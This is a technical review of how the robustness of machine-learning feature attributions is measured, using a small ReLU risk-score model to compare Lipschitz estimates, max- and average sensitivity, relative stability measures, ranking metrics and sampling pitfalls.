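# Lipschitz continuity, averaging and regularisation in measuring and improving the robustness of model explanations

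## Background: explanations, robustness and faithfulness

A feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by giving a score to each feature of the input, such as a pixel, a word or a blood-test result. The scores form a vector as long as the input. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) give the example of a model that predicts flu. The attribution lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can then judge whether the prediction has a sensible basis.

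In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) mention developers and American lenders, as well as doctors, as audiences for explanations. Developers look for features a model should not be relying on, and lenders must by law state the principal reasons when they refuse credit. All of these people need the attribution to describe the model correctly (faithfulness), and most also expect it to stay much the same when the input barely changes (robustness). An attribution can have either property without the other.

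### A model small enough to work by hand

Two inputs are enough to show the difficulty. Let

$$f(x_1, x_2) = |x_1| + 0.5\,x_2,$$

and read $f$ as a risk score, $x_1$ as a patient's temperature in degrees above normal, and $x_2$ as some second reading. Fever and chill both raise the risk. The formula is also a tiny neural network, because $|x_1| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1)$. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function $\max(z, 0)$, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero.

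The simplest attribution for such a model is the gradient explanation, which scores each feature by the derivative of the output with respect to that feature. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) defined it for the probability that a classifier assigns to a class. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied it to images. They used the gradient to approximate the model linearly around one image, so the pixels with the largest derivatives are those that need to change least to affect the output most.

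A patient at $(0.1, 0)$ has a risk score of 0.1 and a gradient of $(1, 0.5)$. If the temperature reading drops by 0.2 degrees, the patient moves to $(-0.1, 0)$, where the risk score is still 0.1 but the gradient is $(-1, 0.5)$. A thermometer error too small to matter clinically can therefore reverse the sign of temperature's score in the explanation without changing the prediction.

This looks contrived, but kinks of this kind are the normal condition of a ReLU network. Consider a network with one hidden layer,

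$$f(x) = \sum_k v_k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_k \cdot x + b_k).$$

The derivative of a ReLU is 1 where its input is positive and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the network is therefore the sum of $v_k w_k$ over the units with positive input, and it stays constant as long as no unit switches on or off. When the input crosses the surface $w_k \cdot x + b_k = 0$, unit $k$ switches and the gradient abruptly gains or loses $v_k w_k$, although the output is continuous. In the two-feature model, both units switch at $x_1 = 0$. As $x_1$ goes from positive to negative, the first unit turns off, which removes $(1, 0)$ from the gradient, and the second turns on, which adds $(-1, 0)$, so the gradient changes by $(-2, 0)$.

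An image classifier can have many thousands of units, each with its own switching surface, so an input is seldom far from one. In deeper layers the surfaces bend, and the weights of later layers scale each jump in the gradient. Because the surfaces have no volume, the gradient exists at almost every input, but this does not limit how quickly it varies. Smooth activation functions remove the kinks, but a tight bend can still change the gradient nearly as much over nearly as short a distance.

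### Other attribution methods

Four other methods recur throughout the literature on robustness.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input (such as a black image) to the actual input, then multiplies each component by the change in that feature. Sundararajan et al. motivate the method with the function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, which would suggest that the feature is irrelevant, but Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives it a score of 1, the function's full increase.

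LIME, developed by Ribeiro and colleagues, runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model, usually linear, to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The fitted coefficients are the feature scores. SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adds features one at a time, measures how much each one changes the model's expected output, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders. Occlusion is more direct than either. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across an image and recorded how the classifier's output changed at each position.

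On the two-feature model the methods give the following scores.

| Method | Setting | At (0.1, 0) | At (−0.1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient explanation | none needed | (1, 0.5) | (−1, 0.5) |
| Integrated Gradients | baseline (0, 0) | (0.1, 0) | (0.1, 0) |
| Linear fit in the manner of LIME | all inputs within 0.4 on each axis, equally weighted | (0.37, 0.5) | (−0.37, 0.5) |
| SHAP | absent features set to 0 | (0.1, 0) | (0.1, 0) |
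| Occlusion | covered feature set to 0 | (0.1, 0) | (0.1, 0) |

All of these entries are correct. The gradient measures how the output would respond to a small further change. Integrated Gradients, SHAP and occlusion measure how much of the output is due to a feature differing from zero, which is 0.1 on either side of the kink. The linear fit lies in between because its window covers part of both arms of the V, and a wider or narrower window would give a different number. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue more generally in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that a score is meaningful only relative to the baseline, path or set of perturbations used to compute it. So when two methods give different scores for the same prediction, they may be measuring different things.

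### Robust and faithful

An explanation is robust if it changes little when the input changes little, and faithful if it correctly describes how the model's output depends on its input. One can check robustness without looking at the model, by comparing the explanations of neighbouring inputs, but checking faithfulness requires comparing the explanation with the model itself.

An explanation can be robust but unfaithful. Suppose hospital software returns the attribution $(0, 1)$ for every patient. This attribution never changes, so it is as robust as possible, but it gives temperature a score of zero in a model where temperature matters a great deal. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, observe that minimising sensitivity alone leads to a constant explanation, which is useless. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) adds a condition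 of local faithfulness to rule out such explanations.

The gradient of the two-feature model, by contrast, is faithful but not robust. A rise in temperature increases the risk when the temperature is just above normal and decreases it when just below. The attributions for these two nearby inputs therefore have opposite signs, though both correctly describe the model's local behaviour.

Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, insist on distinguishing the sensitivity of the model from the sensitivity of the explanation. The model's output does not change between $(0.1, 0)$ and $(-0.1, 0)$, but its gradient explanation reverses. If the output instead jumps between two neighbouring inputs, an explanation that tracks the model must also change sharply, and an explanation method should not hide this.

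How much robustness to ask for depends on what the explanation is for. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that similar inputs should get similar explanations, partly because an explanation that is valid at a point should also hold nearby. But they ask whether this is fair to demand when the model is erratic. They answer that someone debugging the model wants an exact trace from output back to input, including any unstable features the model uses. Someone trying to learn about the phenomenon behind the data instead wants the features that the model uses consistently across a neighbourhood, and can ask for explanations even more robust than the model. In the hospital example, the engineer should see the sign flip. The nurse is better served by being told that risk rises with distance from normal temperature, which a single slope cannot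 express.

Shanklin and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the model's behaviour on a particular input. They show that formal versions of this requirement can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One version, infidelity, compares how an attribution predicts the model's output will change when the input changes with how the output actually changes. "Faithful" is not a precise term until the user has decided which changes to the input matter.

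### Bounding, averaging and retraining

Subhash and colleagues find three ideas behind the various measures of an explanation's sensitivity: Lipschitz continuity, averaging and regularisation. These ideas also suggest ways to deal with an explanation that changes too much, by bounding the change, averaging it out, or training a model that changes less.

**Lipschitz constants.** The Lipschitz constant of a function $g$ over a region is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, taken over all pairs of points in the region:

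$$L = \sup_{x \neq y} \frac{\|g(x) - g(y)\|}{\|x - y\|}.$$

The supremum, written sup, is the largest value that the ratio reaches or approaches. For $g(x) = x^2$, the ratio is $|x + y|$. Between 0 and 1 it never exceeds 2, so $L = 2$, and moving the input by 0.01 moves the output by at most 0.02. Between 0 and 10, $L = 20$. No constant covers the whole number line, because the curve keeps getting steeper. A constant is global if it covers the entire input space and local if it covers only the surroundings of a point. For example, the local constant within 0.1 of $x = 1$ is $L = 2.2$.

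Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider only local Lipschitz continuity meaningful for explanations, because there is no reason to expect two very distant inputs to have similar explanations. They also fix one member of each pair at the input under study, which lowers the constant in the previous example slightly, from 2.2 to 2.1. With or without this restriction, the Lipschitz constant puts an upper limit on max-sensitivity, the most an explanation can change within a given radius.

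A model can have a global Lipschitz constant even when its gradient does not. The two-feature model has a constant of $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 1.12$, so its output never changes abruptly. But its gradient changes by 2 between $(0.1, 0)$ and $(-0.1, 0)$, a distance of 0.2, which gives a ratio of 10. Between $(0.01, 0)$ and $(-0.01, 0)$ the ratio is 100, and it grows without limit as the points approach the kink, so the gradient has no global constant. At distances of less than 0.1 from $(0.1, 0)$, however, the gradient does not change at all, and its local constant is 0. Someone who tests only within that distance will find the explanation perfectly robust.

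**Averaging.** Averaging a function replaces its value at each point with the mean of its values nearby. Two neighbouring points share most of their surroundings, so their means cannot differ by much, even where the original function jumps. For example, the first component of the gradient is $-1$ to the left of the kink and $+1$ to the right. If we average it over every $x_1$ within 0.2 of each point, the window at $x_1 = 0.1$ runs from $-0.1$ to $0.3$. A quarter of that window is left of the kink and three quarters is right of it, so the mean is 0.5. At $x_1 = -0.1$ the mean is $-0.5$. The averaged score rises linearly from $-1$ at $x_1 = -0.2$ to $1$ at $x_1 = 0.2$, so it has a Lipschitz constant of 5, where the original had none. SmoothGrad applies the same idea with Gaussian noise in place of a fixed window. Averaging leaves the model unchanged, but the new score of 0.5 is not the slope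 of the model in $x_1$ at any point. It summarises a neighbourhood, and whether this makes it less faithful depends on whether the user was asking about the neighbourhood or about the patient.

**Regularisation.** The third route changes the model. Many functions fit a given set of training data about equally well, and regularisation adds a penalty or constraint to training that steers it towards the smoother or simpler ones. Suppose the data follow $|x_1| + 0.5\,x_2$ exactly, with $x_1$ spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$, and a developer trains a model of the form $a|x_1| + 0.5\,x_2$ in which only $a$ can vary. The mean squared error is $(a - 1)^2/3$. With a penalty of $\lambda a^2$ on the steepness of the slope, training minimises

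$$\frac{(a - 1)^2}{3} + \lambda a^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad a = \frac{1}{1 + 3\lambda}.$$

Without a penalty, $a = 1$. With $\lambda = 1/3$, $a$ falls to 0.5, the gradient at $(0.1, 0)$ becomes $(0.5, 0.5)$, and crossing the kink changes the gradient by 1 instead of 2. This penalty shrinks the jump but does not remove it. Rounding off the kink would require a more flexible model and a penalty on how fast the gradient changes.

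The new gradient explanation happens to match the averaged one at this point, but 0.5 is now the actual slope of the model in use. The retrained model predicts less accurately, since it gives temperature half the weight that best fits the data. Retraining also requires control over the model, which an outside auditor usually lacks.

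## Choosing a measure of how much an explanation changes

Making explanations more robust requires a measure of how much they change, and the choice of measure can decide which explanation method looks best. Many measures are variations on one that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed. They wanted an explanation to hold for an input's close neighbours, and they also gave a practical reason to keep the measure low, which is that people use explanations to predict. A nurse who learns that risk rises by 1 per degree will apply that slope to the next reading, so the explanation has to approximate the full model over at least a small neighbourhood.

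Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) give a medical example in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. A model might correctly class two almost identical pathology images as malignant while the attribution points to a different region in each. A doctor who used the attribution to choose a biopsy site would then be directed to two different places. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found a similar case in a photograph of a bull mastiff, where a barely visible change left the classifier's probability at about 0.731 but produced a very different gradient explanation.

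### The local Lipschitz estimate

Write $\phi(x)$ for the attribution at input $x$. The local Lipschitz estimate compares $x$ with other inputs within a distance $\epsilon$ and keeps the largest ratio:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{0 < \|x' - x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2}{\|x - x'\|_2}.$$

For the patient at $(0.1, 0)$ in the two-feature model, with $\epsilon = 0.2$, the gradient explanation changes from $(1, 0.5)$ to $(-1, 0.5)$ as soon as $x_1$ drops below zero, just over 0.1 away. The change is 2, so the ratio of change to distance approaches $2/0.1 = 20$. The neighbour $(-0.1, 0)$ gives a ratio of only 10, because it is twice as far away and the explanation stays the same past the kink.

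Sarpong and Commey list global Lipschitz continuity, which requires a single constant to cover every pair of inputs, among the axioms proposed for attributions. This is stronger than continuity, and they note that raw gradients fail both in practice. The global condition also applies to pairs such as a patient with a high fever and one with hypothermia, whose explanations ought to differ.

A ball of radius $\epsilon$ makes sense for temperatures but not for categories. Nobody has 0.03 more of a marital status. For such data Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola replace the ball with the real examples in a dataset $X$ that happen to lie nearby:

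$$\tilde{L}_X(x) = \max_{x' \in X,\; 0 < \|x' - x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2}{\|x - x'\|_2}.$$

They applied this version to a logistic regression model on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with categorical features, using about 600 test examples as $X$. This version is trivial to compute and never uses an impossible combination of features, but it is weaker because it covers only neighbours in the dataset. A defendant with no close neighbours gets no score, which is easy to mistake for evidence that the explanation is stable.

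Neither formula has a threshold for an acceptable value. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value is ideal, and they use the numbers only to compare methods. On raw data the values depend on the units, although they call the ratios unitless. If the hospital records temperature in Fahrenheit, the kink is 0.18 degrees away instead of 0.1, and the slopes are ±0.56 instead of ±1. The estimate for the same patient and model then falls from 20 to about 6.2. A ratio close to 1, which Agarwal and colleagues mention as a target in a 2022 paper, therefore cannot work as a target across datasets.

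Comparisons within one method are safer because all the values are on the same scale, so no ideal value is needed. In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) computed the estimate for SHAP, with a radius of 0.1 and 30 sampled neighbours, and found that it tended to be higher for inputs where the classes overlap in the data. They propose showing feature scores only where this overlap is low.

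### Size of the change and speed of the change

Yeh and colleagues drop the division by distance. Their max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation within a radius $r$:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x, r) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|.$$

If $r$ is the error of a thermometer, max-sensitivity measures how wrong the explanation could be because of that error. For the patient at $(0.1, 0)$ and a radius of $r = 0.2$, max-sensitivity is 2.

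The two measures are linked by an inequality with a short proof. Let $L$ be the local Lipschitz value within radius $r$. Any $x'$ in the ball then satisfies

$$\|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\| \le L\,\|x' - x\| \le L\,r,$$

and taking the maximum over $x'$ gives $\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x, r) \le L\,r$. In the example, this says $2 \le 20 \times 0.2 = 4$. There is slack because the whole jump happens halfway to the edge of the ball. An explanation that changes at a steady rate leaves no slack: the gradient of $x^2$ is $2x$, so $L = 2$ and max-sensitivity is exactly $2r$. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* proves a similar point about a bound that multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the model and of the explanation. Without further assumptions, nobody can improve it for all cases.

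The reverse inequality does not hold. As the patient's temperature approaches normal, the jump of 2 gets closer, so the local Lipschitz value rises without limit, from 200 at $(0.01, 0)$ to 2,000 at $(0.001, 0)$. A definition that lets both inputs vary gives infinity for every patient whose ball contains the kink. Max-sensitivity stays at 2 throughout. Yeh and colleagues point out that, more generally, the gradient of a ReLU network can have an unbounded local Lipschitz constant, but max-sensitivity is finite whenever the scores are bounded. They preferred max-sensitivity partly because random sampling estimates it more reliably.

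Whether 2 or 2,000 is the better description depends on whether the user knows the size of the measurement error. Max-sensitivity suits a user who does. The Lipschitz value is more useful when the size is unknown, because a finite value limits the change at every distance up to $\epsilon$.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define max-sensitivity slightly differently. They allow any distance between explanations and any distance between inputs, take the neighbours from a dataset, and count only neighbours with the same prediction as $x$. They also define average sensitivity, which weights the changes by a probability distribution $P_x$ centred on $x$:

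$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\mathrm{avg}}(x, r) = \int_{\|x' - x\| \le r,\; f(x') = f(x)} D\big(\phi(x), \phi(x')\big)\, P_x(x')\, dx'.$$

Here $f$ is the predicted class and $D$ the chosen distance. Suppose that every reading in the example leads to the same class, and that only the temperature varies, uniformly within 0.2 of the true value. The explanation changes by 2 for the quarter of readings that fall beyond the kink and does not change for the rest, so the average change is 0.5. The change for any one reading is either 0 or 2, which is a reason to report the maximum as well as the average. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) recommends this for high-stakes settings, where a single large deviation can matter even if the average looks acceptable.

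The next table compares the gradient explanation with Integrated Gradients and an explanation that returns zero for every patient. The radius is 0.2, and again only the temperature varies in the average.

| Explanation at (0.1, 0) | Max-sensitivity | Average sensitivity | Local Lipschitz value | Max-sensitivity as a share of the attribution's length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (1, 0.5) | 2 | 0.5 | 20 | 179% |
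| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0): (0.1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.075 | 1 | 200% |
| Always (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The zero explanation has the best score in every column where it has a value, although it is useless. Integrated Gradients looks ten or twenty times more robust than the gradient in absolute terms, but slightly less robust in percentage terms. It looks better in absolute terms because its scores are contributions to a risk of 0.1, which are smaller numbers than the gradient's slopes of about 1.

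### Relative stability

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, built a family of measures around percentage changes so that they could compare methods with different scales. Relative input stability is

$$\mathrm{RIS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\| \dfrac{\phi(x) - \phi(x')}{\phi(x)} \right\|_p}{\max\left( \left\| \dfrac{x - x'}{x} \right\|_p,\; \epsilon_{\min} \right)}.$$

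The divisions inside the norms are done feature by feature, $x'$ ranges over neighbours with the same predicted label, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ is a small positive lower bound. Despite the name, a high value means an unstable explanation.

The other two measures keep the numerator but change the denominator. Relative representation stability divides by the percentage change in the model's internal representation, such as the outputs of a hidden layer. Relative output stability divides by the absolute change in the logits, the raw scores that a classifier turns into probabilities.

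The new denominators are needed because the model may represent two inputs differently even when they look alike to a person. Agarwal and colleagues trained a small network to separate two rings of points and made slightly perturbed copies of one input. All the copies kept the same label, but the hidden layer placed some of them far from the original and close to the other class. They argue that a faithful explanation should change if the model reaches the same answer in a different way. Dividing by the change in the representation allows for this. Relative output stability allows for it more crudely, but an auditor can compute it without seeing inside the model.

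Using percentages removes the dependence on a feature's scale but introduces a dependence on where its zero is. If the patient is moved to $(0.1, 1)$, so that no feature is zero, then just past the kink the temperature score has changed by 200% and the temperature by 100%, so relative input stability is 2. It is also 2 if the temperature is measured in Fahrenheit degrees above normal. But if the hospital records the temperature itself, 37.1°C, and the model subtracts 37 internally, the same step is a change of 0.27%, and relative input stability rises to about 740. Neither the model nor the gradient explanation has changed. Percentage changes are therefore meaningful only for features with a natural zero, such as counts or incomes.

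Values near zero cause more problems. At the original patient, $(0.1, 0)$, the second reading is zero, so its percentage change is undefined. The floor $\epsilon_{\min}$ keeps the denominator as a whole from being too small, but it doesn't apply to the division by $\phi(x)$ in the numerator. A feature whose score goes from 0.0001 to 0.01 contributes a change of 9,900%, even if every reader would ignore that feature. In relative output stability, the floor can determine the result. The risk score is 0.6 at both $(0.1, 1)$ and $(-0.1, 1)$, so the denominator equals the floor. The ratio is 2,000 with a floor of 0.001 and 20,000 with a floor of 0.0001.

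Agarwal and colleagues link the three measures through the Lipschitz constants of the network's layers. If $L_1$ is the constant of the hidden layer $h_1$, the layer's output changes by at most $L_1$ times the change in the input. Dividing a given change in the explanation by the change in the input therefore gives at most $L_1$ times what one gets from dividing by the change in $h_1$. The same step from the hidden layer to the logits uses a constant $L_2$. After conversion to percentages, they print the results as

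$$\mathrm{RIS} \le \lambda_1 L_1\, \mathrm{RRS}, \qquad \mathrm{RRS} \le \lambda_2 L_2\, \mathrm{ROS},$$

where RRS and ROS are relative representation and output stability, $\lambda_1 = \|h_1(x)\| / \|x\|$ and $\lambda_2 = \|h_1(x)\|$. An explanation that is stable relative to the output would then also be stable relative to the representation and the input.

The proof has two faults. First, the last step towards the first inequality inverts $\lambda_1$, which should be $\|x\| / \|h_1(x)\|$. If the hidden layer halves its input, for example, percentage changes are the same before and after it, so RIS equals RRS, but the printed $\lambda_1 L_1$ is only 1/4. Second, the proof treats feature-by-feature division as if it were division by the length of the whole vector. If the hidden layer only rotates its input by 45 degrees, $L_1$ and $\lambda_1$ are both 1. When the input moves from $(0.700,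 0.714)$ to $(0.693, 0.721)$, a change of 1.4% by the formula, the hidden layer moves from $(1, 0.01)$ to $(1, 0.02)$, a change of 100%. The input ratio for this pair is about 70 times the representation ratio, although under the inequality it cannot be larger. With $\lambda_1$ corrected, both inequalities hold if one divides by vector lengths throughout and no denominator falls below its floor. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, the printed version was never violated, and the bound was on average 233% above the measured value.

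Those experiments covered three datasets: German bank customers, COMPAS defendants and an American income survey called Adult. For each dataset, Agarwal and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer, sampled 100 test points, and made 50 perturbed copies of each point. They compared seven explanation methods, including a control that assigned scores at random. None was completely stable. SmoothGrad beat the other methods on the representation and output measures, by 12.7% on average.

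That is a modest lead for a method designed to reduce variation, and the set-up may have helped, because SmoothGrad averaged over noise with the same setting, 0.05, that produced the perturbed copies. The experiment was also a weak test of the idea behind the representation measure, because for the neural network Agarwal and colleagues used the hidden layer before its ReLU. The values there are still a linear function of the input plus a constant, and any difference in the route inputs take through the network arises after that point.

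A much larger comparison shows how far the conclusions depend on the measure. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, evaluated 17 explanation methods with 20 metrics on images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds. The local Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity ranked the methods in much the same order, and the three relative measures agreed closely with one another. The two groups often contradicted each other:

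| Method and data | Local Lipschitz rank | Max-sensitivity rank | Relative input, output and representation ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, images | 1 | 1 | 11, 12, 12 |
| Expected Gradients, images | 9 | 7 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, scans | 1 | 2 | 17, 17, 17 |

Expected Gradients is a variant of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the network, dividing it among the units of each layer. Klein and colleagues normalised every attribution first, so the scale of the scores cannot fully explain the reversals. Scores near zero are a likelier cause. Relevance propagation concentrates its scores on very few features and leaves many others near zero, where a tiny absolute change is a huge percentage change. Klein and colleagues also had to change the type of noise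 for the representation measure, because Gaussian noise could produce infinite values. A study that reports only one of these groups can make a method look like the best or the worst, depending on which group it reports.

### Distances and rankings

A doctor who reads a list of the top five reasons for a prediction sees a ranking rather than a Euclidean distance, so many studies compare rankings. Top-$k$ intersection is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring features that two attributions have in common. Spearman's rank correlation compares the full orderings and ranges from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Kendall's rank correlation also compares orderings, by checking whether pairs of features keep their order. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) uses top-$k$ intersection and Kendall's correlation alongside cosine similarity, which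 compares the directions of two score vectors and ignores their lengths.

Ranking-based and distance-based measures can give opposite results when features have nearly equal scores. If the scores of two features change from $(0.50, 0.49)$ to $(0.49, 0.50)$, the Euclidean distance is 0.014 and the cosine similarity is 0.9998, but the top feature is different, so top-1 intersection falls from 1 to 0.

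The opposite error, missing a real change, is more serious. Ghorbani and colleagues take absolute values and divide each by their sum before ranking, so that a uniform rescaling of the scores does not count as a change. In the two-feature model, this turns both $(1, 0.5)$ and $(-1, 0.5)$ into $(0.67, 0.33)$. Temperature still ranks first and every ranking measure gives perfect agreement, although the explanation has changed from "a rise in temperature increases the risk" to "a rise in temperature reduces it". The cosine similarity of the signed scores is −0.6. Absolute values suit a user who only needs to know which features influence the model most, but a lender who must say whether a customer's income counted for or against the application needs the signs.

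Zeros also distort rank correlations. *A Note about* (2018) comments on an experiment that compared attributions before and after randomising a network's weights. It demonstrates the distortion with random vectors of 784 numbers, the size of a small image of a handwritten digit. When two otherwise unrelated vectors are zero in the same half of their entries, their Spearman correlation is above 0.8. Attributions for digits often share zeros because methods such as Integrated Gradients give a black pixel a score of zero when the baseline is black. The note suggests ranking only the pixels that differ from the baseline.

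Rankings are needed more for text than for images, because there is no obvious distance between two words to divide by. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports how much explanations change as a growing share of a sentence's words is altered. One measure is the overlap between the half of the words with the largest absolute scores before and after the alteration. The other is Spearman's correlation with negative values set to zero, on the grounds that they are not meaningful here and would lower the average. Setting them to zero gives a reversed ranking the same score as an unrelated one. Both measures match words by position, so they work for substitutions but not directly for insertions or deletions.

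LIME and many implementations of SHAP sample at random, so their scores can differ between runs even when the input is unchanged. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) estimates the distribution of each feature's score over many runs and measures how much the distributions overlap. If two features' distributions overlap heavily, the order of those features is mostly due to chance. It makes sense to check this before perturbing the input, since the explainer's randomness will otherwise look like sensitivity to the input.

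### Changes that an explanation ought to show

Measures that divide by the input distance, or have no denominator, count a change in the explanation as a fault. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that the fault may lie with the model. When they added noise drawn uniformly from −0.05 to 0.05 to an image, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. With noise from −0.06 to 0.06, it misclassified 85%. The copies still looked like the original, but the network classified many of them as different objects, so a change in the explanation would have been correct.

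Their alternative counts two inputs as similar only if the model's outputs are also similar. Let $F_y(x)$ be the logit of the predicted class. Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR) is the average change in the explanation,

$$\mathrm{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}\,\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2,$$

over inputs $x'$ with $|F_y(x) - F_y(x')| \le \delta$ and $\|x - x'\|_2 \le \rho$. To find such inputs, Kiourti and colleagues train a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. They train a new one for each input, using about 1,500 copies of that input as the real images. This takes about 46 seconds for a small colour picture and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

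Kiourti and colleagues tested OSR on handwritten digits, small photographs and chest X-rays, with one accurate and one poorly trained model for each. Ordinary sensitivity ranked Integrated Gradients last on the accurate photograph model (83.9% accuracy) and fourth on the poor one (56.9%). OSR ranked the methods in the same order on both models for all three datasets, which they take as evidence that it measures the explanation method and not the quality of the network.

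The objection is sound, but the evidence for the remedy is weaker. A measure can rank explanation methods in the same order on every model just because their scores differ in scale. OSR uses plain Euclidean distances, so a method that produces larger scores will tend to look less robust on every model unless the scores are normalised first. The condition on the outputs is also loose in practice. Kiourti and colleagues deliberately choose a high $\delta$, which is 5 for their example images. If the other logits stay the same, a fall of 5 in the predicted class's logit divides its odds by almost 150. As printed, the term they add to the training loss reaches zero only once the logit has fallen by at least $\delta$, so it pushes the outputs for the generated images away from the original output instead of keeping them close.

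A tighter condition would not solve the problem in the two-feature model. The patients at $(0.1, 0)$ and $(-0.1, 0)$ have the same risk score, so OSR counts them as similar for any $\delta$. It then treats the reversal of the gradient between them as a defect, although the reversal describes the model correctly. Agarwal and colleagues looked inside the network because a model can behave differently at two points where its outputs are equal.

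Local Surrogate Stability, which *There is More to Attention* (2025) presents alongside the local Lipschitz criterion, does something similar using a simple substitute model, built from the explanation to assess the original model's local behaviour. It penalises explanations that change when this behaviour does not, which makes it close to a test of faithfulness. Any measure that allows for legitimate changes needs more than the explanations themselves to identify which changes are legitimate.

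### Matching the measure to the question

| Question | Measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| How abruptly can the explanation change near this input? | Local Lipschitz estimate | Depends on units; has no upper limit near a ReLU kink |
| How much can an error of known size change it? | Max-sensitivity | Favours methods with small scores |
| How much does a typical error change it? | Average sensitivity | Can hide a rare reversal |
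| Does it change by a larger percentage than the input does? | Relative input stability | Needs features with a natural zero, and no scores near zero |
| Does it change more than the model's internal processing? | Relative representation stability | Needs access to the model; depends on the layer |
| Does it change when the output hardly does? | Relative output stability or OSR | Equal outputs can have different causes |
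| Do similar people get similar explanations, when the data are categorical? | Finite-sample local Lipschitz estimate | Gives no reading for people without close neighbours |
| Would a reader see the same main features? | Top-$k$ intersection | Near-ties count as large changes; absolute values hide reversed signs |
| Do the important words stay the same when some words of a text change? | Top-50% overlap and Spearman correlation | Both match words by position |
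| Would a second run give the same ranking? | Overlap of score distributions across runs | Tests the explainer's randomness, not its response to the input |

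## Estimating the measure and avoiding false readings

Max-sensitivity and the local Lipschitz estimate are both maxima over infinitely many neighbours, but an auditor can compute only a finite number of explanations. The usual way to estimate either one has five steps:

1. Choose the neighbourhood: its radius, its shape and the features that may vary.
2. Discard neighbours for which the model's prediction changes.
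3. Normalise the attributions if the aim is to compare explanation methods.
4. Search for the neighbour whose explanation differs most from the original.
5. Repeat this for many test inputs and combine the results.

Even a good search in step 4 gives only a lower bound on the true maximum, because it covers only part of the neighbourhood and could miss the largest value. A high reading therefore proves that an explanation is unstable, since the auditor can show the neighbour that caused it, but a low reading may only mean that the search missed such a neighbour. Sarpong and Commey describe max-sensitivity as a bound on how much an attribution can change within the radius, which is true of the exact maximum but not of a sampled estimate.

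### Radius, sample count and shape

If we vary only the temperature of the patient at $(0.1, 0)$ in the two-feature model, uniformly within a radius of 0.05, no neighbour reaches the kink and the gradient explanation scores a perfect 0. At a radius of 0.2, it scores 2, provided the search finds a neighbour past the kink.

| Radius | True max-sensitivity | Share of neighbours past the kink | Chance that 10 random neighbours all miss it | Chance that 50 all miss it |
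|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | nothing to miss | nothing to miss |
| 0.11 | 2 | 4.5% | 63% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 25% | 5.6% | under one in a million |
| 0.5 | 2 | 40% | 0.6% | under one in a million |

At a radius of 0.2, each random neighbour has a three-quarters chance of being on the same side as the patient, so the chance that all 10 are is $(3/4)^{10} \approx 0.056$. If 10 samples all show no change, an auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that at most 26% of neighbours have a different explanation. With 50 samples, this upper limit falls to 6%.

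The 0 at a radius of 0.05 is correct for a thermometer accurate to within 0.05 degrees, but it is misleading if reported without the radius or used for a thermometer that errs by 0.2. Images usually have no instrument error from which to set the radius. *SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) based it on the distance between examples of different classes in the dataset, which gave 0.03 for small photographs and 0.05 for faces.

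The shape of the neighbourhood matters more as the number of features grows. Suppose the patient's record has 98 more readings that the model ignores. The true max-sensitivity at a radius of 0.2 is still 2. But a random point's distance from the centre of a 100-dimensional ball is spread over all 100 features, so the temperature almost never moves by half the radius. The chance that a random neighbour crosses the kink falls to about four in a hundred million, and half a million samples would have only a 2% chance of including one that does.

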